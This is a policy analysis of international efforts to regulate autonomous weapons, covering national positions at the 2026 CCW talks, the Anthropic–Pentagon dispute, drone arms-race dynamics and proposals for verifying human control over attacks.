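
The Pentagon issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised them in January 2023. The directive uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said a commander can exercise judgment over the use of force by deciding when, where and against what to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The directive uses the word "appropriate" because, in the American view, no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

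The directive instead requires senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Engineers must also test the weapons under realistic conditions. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. A drone that only finishes an attack on a target an operator has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and normally needs no such review. The Air Force's promise that CCAs will not release weapons by themselves is therefore stricter than the directive. The service could drop that promise without violating the directive, provided the aircraft passed the review.

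The United States opposes a treaty because, it says, humanitarian law already covers every weapon. In its view, the hard part is spelling out what that law requires of these weapons. In September it asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges in which governments describe how they apply the law. It argued that these exchanges would build confidence by themselves.

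*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports a senior diplomat's view that the US position had hardened over the previous six months towards something like guidelines. The United States formally asked at least six countries to support its changes to the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that it wanted a consensus, since it could simply have refused to join one if it wanted the talks to fail.

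### Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm in war. It says human control matters to compliance with the law, but each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. It wants the CCW's expert group to remain a place for discussion and considers talks anywhere else counterproductive. A Russian paper from 2022 defined lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed systems "other than ordnance". That exception could exclude one-way attack drones, since they are in effect munitions.

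China's definition is the narrowest. In a 2018 paper it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. A drone that people could switch off during its task would not qualify. China has supported banning the use of weapons that fit this description, and in 2022 it proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The best argument for this definition is that governments could ban the most dangerous machines quickly without obstructing useful technology. But almost no general would want a weapon with all five features, so China would give up nothing by accepting the ban. In September 2026 China said only that it supported developing rules within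 the CCW and expected a mandate that everyone could accept.

India stresses that states "inhabit different security realities" and that any framework must not stigmatise the technology or impede research. It wants more time for structured discussion, in which governments could also compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. It opposes parallel sets of rules in other forums. Turkey goes further, saying that the experts' work should never become the basis for a binding treaty.

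Israel said little in September beyond praising the CCW and insisting that the experts' report does not prejudge the form of the outcome. The EU diplomats named it among the states resisting binding rules. Ukraine did not speak in that debate, although its army probably has more experience with these weapons than any other except Russia's. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine is short of soldiers and fighting under constant jamming, so its argument for such weapons is based on survival.

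| Who | Definition used | What they would ban | What they would restrict | Legal form sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch | Weapons that select and attack targets without a further human command | Weapons without meaningful human control; weapons that target people | All others, to use under meaningful human control | Treaty, in any forum |
| Red Cross | The experts' wording | Weapons with unpredictable effects; weapons that target people | All others, to targets that are military by nature | CCW protocol, negotiated in 2027 |
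| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | The experts' wording, as a start | To be negotiated; Brazil names weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit | All others, with rules on control, predictability and traceability | CCW treaty |
| France and Germany | The experts' wording | Weapons wholly outside human control and command | All others | France: part binding, part not; Germany: an "international instrument" |
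| Britain | The experts' wording | Nothing beyond existing law | Human involvement that suits the context | A new CCW mandate; resisted binding rules |
| United States | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention | Nothing beyond existing law | National review; "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Guidelines |
| Russia | 2022: uncrewed systems "other than ordnance" | Nothing beyond existing law | Each state decides | Further discussion |
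| China | 2018: five features, including that nobody can stop it | Use of weapons with those features | "Acceptable" weapons, under existing law | Whatever the CCW agrees by consensus |
| India | The experts' wording | Nothing beyond existing law | National measures, with exchanges of practice | Framework without new obligations |
| Israel | The experts' wording | Nothing beyond existing law | Existing law | Further discussion; resisted binding rules |
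| Ukraine | None given in the September debate | – | – | – |

"The experts' wording" means only that the government accepted it on 4 September, and several did so with reservations.

### What the experts agreed on 4 September

The experts' group had three years to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. In paragraph 25 of its report, the group characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that work together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect and no operator intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls this a mixed success and explains two problems with it.

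One question is how closely the components must belong together. Earlier drafts referred to an "integrated combination", and later to "functionally integrated" components. A launcher is integrated into a missile battery because the battery cannot fire without it, while a weather station that sends the battery wind data is not. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts it, because many things can operate together without being built for each other. In a modern network, one drone may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a second drone may strike. The next attack may use different machines, so nobody could say in advance what the "weapon" is.

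The other problem is the word "capable". According to the United Nations transcript of that day, the chair put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A CCA with software able to release a missile unaided would count as an autonomous weapon even if its air force always required a pilot's order. Sari points out that sensors and data systems might count as well, because they could supply information for such an attack. Governments might then have to legally review equipment that people don't usually think of as a weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews, and the campaign group is named after that article.

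The chair also explained what counts as choosing a target. People planning an attack choose the targets themselves if they pick out a particular formation. If they instead give the system a class of objects, such as tanks, and it decides which ones to attack, it remains an autonomous weapon. A drone sent after one identified column of trucks could therefore fall outside the description, while a drone told to look for trucks would fall within it. An army that wanted to avoid the label would have a reason to describe its targets as formations.

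The wording on human control also changed. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, included "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the final phrase is "control and human judgment". Control suggests that someone can influence the weapon, for example by stopping it. Judgment can be complete once a commander has decided to launch, which is why the United States prefers the word. With both in the text, each side can claim that its idea survived. Turkey immediately recorded its understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not demand "constant direct human control". Italy noted that people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly.

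The chair had already cut text to get this far. On 3 September he deleted a paragraph because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weaken​ed existing duties. He gave this explanation at that day's meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland called what remained the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. After more deletions the next day, the final report no longer required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, or a person to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission. Brazil said the clear language on prohibitions had been diluted, and that the text no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

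The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted the report, an advantage that a stronger text adopted by majority would lack. So none of them can easily claim later that nobody knows what an autonomous weapon is. The Spanish journalist Morales (2026) is less generous in the headline of *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, writing that the UN defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them.

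### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Delegations continued to talk informally in private, and Russia's objection kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

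*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. He reports that a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to do it in one year, before the wording changed.

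| When | What the proposal said |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
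| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 2 a.m. the treaty's supporters had given up any promise that it would be binding, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. A group of government experts will report in 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

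Consensus explains much of this. Under consensus, a decision passes unless a party objects, so any one of them can block it. If the talks had collapsed, Russia would have kept the status quo of no new rules, while the treaty's supporters would have lost their forum. A state that loses nothing from failure can keep refusing until the others have offered nearly everything. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can pass resolutions over objections. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a resolution urging progress towards negotiations by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. Such resolutions show what most governments want, but they are not binding.

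Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments had put off the problem for two years. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got the non-committal process they wanted and can veto any later step.

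The word "elaborate" is less damaging than the campaigners' reaction suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on Russia's initiative, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a binding treaty five years later. But that mandate named a convention from the start, so the loss of "protocol" in Geneva matters more than the loss of "negotiate", because the parties must argue again in 2028 over what kind of document they have been writing. For treaty supporters, the outcome is better than the five years of talks on guidelines that the United States had asked for, but worse than what a majority of the parties had supported on Tuesday.

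### A treaty without the major military powers

States that want a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as they have done before. When CCW talks on landmines produced only limits in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty the following year. Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A report by the UN Secretary-General recommended the Assembly as the most inclusive forum, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, which also comes from the pro-treaty newsletter that Løvold writes for.

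A less drastic option is to use Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party can propose a new protocol. If a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65 parties. If all 70 parties that its monitors counted as ready to negotiate voted for a conference, they could call one without Russia's consent. They might not all do so, because many of them promised support for talks under the usual rules. Under the convention, such a conference must also adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could use that clause to restore the veto.

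Supporters of a treaty outside the CCW argue that it can change the behaviour of states that never join. The United States did not sign the Mine Ban Treaty, but in 2014 it committed to following the treaty's main rules everywhere except on the Korean peninsula. A treaty would also bind the many countries that buy armed drones without making them, and companies based in member states could not sell banned weapons abroad. It could include the ban on targeting people that the CCW will probably never adopt.

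Singapore made the main case against moving the talks in September. It shares the hope for binding rules, but said a premature treaty without the states that develop and use these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa wants a treaty but also warned against moving the talks, because splitting them among several forums would deepen the divisions. The history of the Mine Ban Treaty also supports these doubts, because a ban that countries drop when they feel threatened offers the least protection where the weapons are most likely to be used. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, withdrew from the treaty.

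A treaty without China, Russia and the United States would do little to prevent their drone swarms from firing on each other automatically, because it would not bind the governments building them. It could do more to slow the spread of cheap people-hunting drones to smaller armies, police forces and armed groups.

Some researchers think the argument over a treaty has itself held up progress. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* blames a debate that seems to offer only two options, negotiating a treaty or not. Norway and Switzerland have tried to avoid that choice by accepting a mixture of binding rules and practical guidelines, which the November mandate would allow.

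### Companies

In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who decides how the armed forces may use an AI model. Anthropic's model Claude was already in use on classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

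In a public statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. But he called today's leading AI systems "simply not reliable enough" for them, and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to improve their reliability. His objection is to the systems' current reliability, unlike that of campaigners who oppose machines killing people on principle.

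The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, and that a supplier could not be allowed to dictate terms to the armed forces. There is a serious argument for this position, since voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no such power over a software company, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work in every lawful operation. But if the Pentagon really had no plans for weapons that operate without human involvement, it would have given up little by accepting the exception.

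On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually given to firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. In late March a federal judge in California suspended the president's order and the designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

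Arms makers are divided. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argues that refusing to build smart weapons leaves armies with stupid ones. He asks where the moral high ground is in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. The comparison is fair for a weapon that replaces a mine, but less so for one that replaces a drone operator, who can also see the bus on video. Anduril and Shield AI both earn money from autonomy, but Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng said in 2024 that nobody wanted AI to make the final decision to kill.

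Other AI companies have moved towards military work. In 2018 Google DeepMind signed a pledge not to take part in making lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 Google removed a promise not to use AI for weapons from its principles. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. OpenAI says its models will run only in the cloud, which makes them hard to build into a drone. The contract bars the Pentagon from using them to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit is therefore only as strict as Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack and which the Pentagon can revise.

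## Why countries keep building, and whether limits could be checked

*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set out in October 2026 to increase its stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. A month later, the Geneva conference put off a decision on binding rules for these weapons. A government may prefer a world with fewer of them and still buy more because it fears being the one without them.

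### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem Jervis (1978) defined in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A country that builds a navy to protect its trade can also use it to blockade a neighbour, whereas a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls Grey's complaint half correct, because the British fleet could seize German colonies and trade.

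Many of the Taiwanese drones that could sink an invasion fleet could also hit airfields on the Chinese mainland. Chinese planners may therefore treat all of Taiwan's drones as a threat and order more of their own.

Jervis expects the security dilemma to ease when a country can survive a surprise, because it then doesn't need to match every purchase its rival makes. He also expects it to ease when weapons compete with urgent needs at home, because governments then behave as though they were less vulnerable. Cheap drones weaken this second restraint. At $400 each, the 3 million small drones Ukraine built in 2025 would cost $1.2 billion, about as much as 13 F-35As.

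### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, turned this kind of rivalry into two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

x and y are the two countries' stocks of weapons, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast the stocks grow. The reaction rates k and l measure how strongly each country responds to its rival's stock. The burden rates a and b measure how much the cost of each country's own stock holds back its building. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

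The race settles if the product of the burden rates exceeds the product of the reaction rates, or ab > kl. Suppose both reaction rates are 0.3, so each country adds 30 drones a year for every 100 its rival has, and both constants are 10. With burden rates of 0.4, the products are 0.16 and 0.09, and both stocks settle at 100, where each country adds 40 drones a year and gives up 40. With burden rates of 0.2, the products are 0.04 and 0.09, and the stocks keep growing. Two countries that start with 100 drones each would have about 444 each after ten years.

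| Burden rates | Product of burdens (reactions: 0.09) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.16 | Both settle at 100 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.10 | They settle at 800 and 500 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.04 | Both keep growing |

One heavily burdened country can therefore stop a race, but only after both have built a lot, and a third rival can restart it. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that every pair among three countries may be stable while the three together are not. If each country in the 0.4 example reacted at 0.3 to two rivals instead of one, it would add 70 drones a year and give up only 40 when each had 100. India, Pakistan and China may be in this position.

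A race can also start between countries that don't want to attack. If both constants are −10 and the burden rates are 0.2, two countries with 90 drones each will gradually disarm, but two with 110 each will race. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a university lecture on the model, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

A lower price reduces the burden of each drone, so it could move two rivals from the first row of the table to the last, depending on what the burden rate means. Smith points out that it could stand for economic strain, as Richardson intended, the pace at which a country moves towards a planned stock, or bureaucratic inertia. Price has an obvious effect only on economic strain.

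Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against total spending, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, as the model predicts. But the plot had only four points, and historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars he counted between 1820 and 1929.

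Later tests have been discouraging, and Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fit better than most. Their military spending followed the pattern from 1962 until about 1997, when it broke down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Richardson himself said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They help show why price might matter, but they can't predict how many drones a country will order next year.

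### What governments are building

The United States publishes the most detailed spending figures. The Pentagon's request for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 includes $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance. Of this, $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels, and $14.4 billion would pay for defences against them. The rest is for moving supplies under attack ($13.5 billion), machines that work together ($4.5 billion), and staff and institutions ($4.3 billion). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a separate one-time sum of about $50 billion, and has spoken of handling hundreds of thousands of one-way attack weapons this year.

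Congress may not agree to the Drone Dominance request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about 12 percent of the request, though the categories may not match and Congress could provide more in a separate law. The same bill has $14 billion for the F-35. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time funding will not be enough and that the armed forces need steady yearly increases.

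The Pentagon is also reorganising. In July 2026 Hegseth put uncrewed systems under a single manager who reports to the top of the department (Williams (2026), *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer (Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). According to a memo of 30 November, the command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, and its mission includes "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

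| Country | Signs of growth | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $53.6 billion request; plans for millions of weapons | China; lessons from Ukraine and Iran |
| China | No published drone budget; press reports in 2024 of an order for almost a million one-way attack drones | Taiwan; the world's largest civilian drone industry |
| Russia | More than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024, according to President Putin | War in Ukraine |
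| Ukraine | From 3,000–5,000 small attack drones in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025 | War with Russia; shortage of shells and soldiers |
| Turkey | TB2 sold to 31 customers; Baykar earned about 90 percent of its 2024 revenue abroad | Exports; embargoes that taught it to build its own |
| Iran | Enough one-way drones for the US to count more than 6,000 intercepted in 2026 | Sanctions that kept it from buying modern jets |

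Thousands of these aircraft can cost a small share of a country's military budget. At $50,000 each, 6,000 Shaheds cost $300 million, about 4 percent of what the Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimated Iran spent on its armed forces in 2024.

Russia and Ukraine fit Richardson's model most closely, since each has multiplied its output while watching the other do the same. But they fire most of what they make, so their production depends on how fast they use drones as well as on the enemy's stock. The numbers may also be levelling off while the technology keeps changing. Russia launched hardly more long-range drones in November 2026 than in July 2025, but many of the later ones were jet-powered, and Ukrainian interceptor crews have had to start again. A model that only counts drones would show almost no race.

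Official Chinese figures look less like a reaction to American spending. China's declared defence budget grew 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, while the defence spending Congress authorised grew by about 10, 3 and 1 percent. This is weak evidence, because China probably leaves some military spending out of the declared budget and outsiders don't know how much goes to drones.

### Race or ordinary modernisation

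Armies replaced horses with trucks without being provoked by a rival, and the same may be true of their drone purchases. Smith explains why rivalry cannot be identified from spending figures alone. Two countries' spending grows rapidly when they react to each other, but also when their arms industries push for more orders or when both fear a third country. If the price of a useful weapon falls everywhere, all countries buy more of it even without an arms race.

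Hegseth's case for the new command supports the modernisation view. He said Ukraine showed the need for a system that adapts quickly, and The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper ones. The Senate committee justifies its whole bill by naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it also complains that the armed forces are slow to learn from modern battlefields. Modernisation and rivalry with those countries are probably both motives.

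Better data could separate them.

| What to measure | A race would show | Modernisation would show | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of orders | Increases after a rival's increases | Increases after prices fall or a war proves the weapon | Ukraine set up a separate drone force in 2024, Russia in 2025, and the US plans one for 2027, which fits both |
| How planners set targets | By the rival's numbers | By their own units' needs | A July 2025 Pentagon order wanted small drones in every squad |
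| Buyers with no armed rival nearby | Few drones | About as many as others | No reliable count |
| Older weapons | They stay, and drones come on top | They shrink as drones replace them | The Senate bill adds 25 F-35s to the Pentagon's base request |
| A rival that cuts back | The other side cuts too | The other side carries on | No case yet |

Before 1914, Britain set the first kind of target, a fleet as large as the next two combined. The squad target is the second kind, because it would be the same whatever China built. To test the rest, researchers would need yearly figures for stocks by type, prices and losses in a dozen or more countries. SIPRI records international transfers of large drones, but not FPVs that workshops assemble from Chinese parts.

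If governments are racing, an agreed limit would save both sides money, and each could accept it if it trusted the other to comply. If they are modernising, a limit would take away something they want whatever their rivals do, so they would ask for more in return.

### The spread to smaller states and armed groups

By 2024, about 40 countries had armed drones and about 30 were making or developing them, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024). Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition (a one-way drone that circles while it looks for a target) in 16 countries. Uncrewed jets are likely to spread more slowly, but Newdick's *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (2026) reports growing interest among European allies. Simkins's *Thunderstruck* (2026) describes an uncrewed attack rotorcraft that Anduril designed to fly with crewed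 helicopters.

Armed groups do not need a supplier of complete weapons. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 had built their own attack drones. The Houthis and the Sudanese paramilitaries, however, rely on foreign help for their long-range drones.

Export controls have done little against this trade. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting states, agreed in 1987 to be strictest about missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. A Shahed flies several times that distance but carries only a tenth of the weight or slightly more, so it falls under looser rules, and Iran is not a member. Parts are even harder to control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Russia's Lancet drone tracks targets with a small commercial computer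 made by the American company Nvidia. They call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile for this purpose and would rather have governments publish how autonomous their weapons are.

### Why software defeats ordinary inspection

Inspectors can count tanks and tell them from tractors. Treaties on nuclear missiles relied on similar physical differences. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts.

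A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can use the same aircraft, camera and computer, and the only difference may be one setting. Altmann thinks armies would reject inspection of their software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, a crew could load another version after the inspectors left. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

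A ban on all armed uncrewed aircraft would be much easier to check, since bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late for one. It would also fail against first-person-view (FPV) drones, because anyone can strap a grenade to a civilian quadcopter in minutes.

### Counting and range limits

Numerical limits suit the largest drones because Reapers, CCAs and Kizilelmas need runways, hangars and factories that satellites can photograph. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It required data exchanges and inspections, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares to those of nuclear treaties. A successor could add uncrewed jets, but Russia left the 1990 treaty in 2023 and NATO members then suspended it.

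Counting small drones would be of little use in checking a limit. Ukraine makes 3 million a year, or about 8,200 a day, so its workshops could exceed a limit of 100,000 in under two weeks.

Limits on range are a little more promising for one-way attack drones. A country that promised not to keep drones with a range over 300 km near a border would give its neighbour more warning, and a Shahed-sized aircraft is big enough to identify in a photograph. The 1987 missile treaty offers a precedent, because a Shahed on a truck seems to fit its definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. But builders can easily extend a drone's range by replacing some of the explosive with fuel or batteries, as the Vyriy 15's makers did when they flew it 110 km with a lighter warhead. Inspectors could measure the fuel tank but would have to trust that nobody fitted a larger one later.

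### Sealed records of each attack

Because nobody can show in advance that a drone is unable to attack by itself, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking afterwards whether a human had ordered each attack. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists that favours a ban. Their scheme works like this:

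1. The operator orders an attack. The control station stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, runs this record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The box adds the time.
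3. The control station sends the code to the aircraft, where a second glass box stores it with the time the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes regularly. The armed force keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks, ask for the records and compute the codes again.

If the codes differ, someone has altered the record. If the weapon fired before the control station issued its order, no human ordered that shot. The inspectors learn nothing about the other attacks, and a record has little military value by the time they see it. Altmann considers the cost negligible, since armed forces already routinely record remote attacks.

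Inspectors could need to check only a few hundred attacks. If one attack in 100 had a false or missing record, examining 300 at random would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such case. But they would have to choose from all the attacks that happened, not from the army's list of codes, because a cheating army would leave its autonomous attacks off the list. To find out which attacks happened, they would need reports from victims and journalists, or wreckage.

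If jamming cuts the link after an operator has lawfully chosen a target, the aircraft never receives the code and the attack looks suspicious. Drones that destroy themselves also destroy their glass boxes. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, but this also requires a working link.

Records also cannot show that the operator thought about the decision, and Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard even to prove which person gave a command. The recordings would at least show how long the operator looked at the target, so an inquiry could distinguish a three-hour review from a 20-second one. They could also help investigate strikes that involved no autonomous weapon. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation into the Tomahawk missile that destroyed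 an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The investigation found that the likely cause was old data in the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, which still listed the site as military. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. With a sealed record, investigators could see exactly what the people who approved that strike were shown, though a government might refuse to hand it over for that reason.

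### Inspections and evidence from the battlefield

Altmann also proposes visits to bases, observers at exercises, and an exchange of photographs and sizes for every armed drone type. European states already exchange such information about tanks and other heavy weapons under an agreement called the Vienna Document. Gubrud and Altmann argue that exercises matter because a powerful autonomous weapon needs large-scale testing that would be hard to hide. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2013, because companies train much of the software in simulators and an air force can test the aircraft openly under remote control.

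*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) relies more on evidence from the battlefield. Armies lose so many drones that investigators can collect the wreckage. A drone with no receiver for commands almost certainly operated autonomously, and one without a chip suited to AI probably did not. Sensors might also record drones responding faster than a person could, and hundreds of drones changing course together suggest that nobody is steering each one.

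Each of these clues has an innocent explanation. Drones may fly together because someone programmed a route for each, and an AI chip may only steer the last seconds of an attack that an operator ordered. The parts of the Russian V2U, for example, showed that it could select targets itself but not whether it had done so. Military drones may also encrypt or destroy their data. Kallenborn says forensics is no panacea and hopes mainly to deter the worst cases.

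### Bans that held and bans that failed

Good verification has been neither necessary nor sufficient.

| Ban | How anyone checks it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | No checks | Armies have mostly respected it |
| Submarines sinking merchant ships without warning, 1930 and 1936 | No checks | Germany broke it on the first day of war with Britain in 1939; the US dropped it hours after Pearl Harbor |
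| Biological weapons, 1972 | No formal checks | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | Inspections and neutron measurements | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Inspectors at declared sites | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used sarin after joining |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No checks | Armies have respected it |
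| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Members report on themselves | 111 states signed; Russia and Ukraine, which did not, have both used them |

Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers as proof that states often obey rules nobody enforces. Armies lost little by accepting these bans, since ordinary bullets and bombs serve the same purpose. But navies at war would not accept the rule that submarines must surface to warn merchant ships, because it took away the submarine's main advantage and made it an easy target.

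Drones are closer to submarines than to blinding lasers, because an army at war would give up a good deal if its drones had to wait for human approval. Where jamming cuts the link, such a drone cannot complete its attack. Under a ban limited to weapons that target people, armies would give up less because they could still use autonomous drones against tanks and radars, but they would still lose a lot in Ukraine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also mentions that no state has ever used its right under the chemical weapons treaty to demand a surprise inspection of another, so a right to inspect may not lead to inspections.

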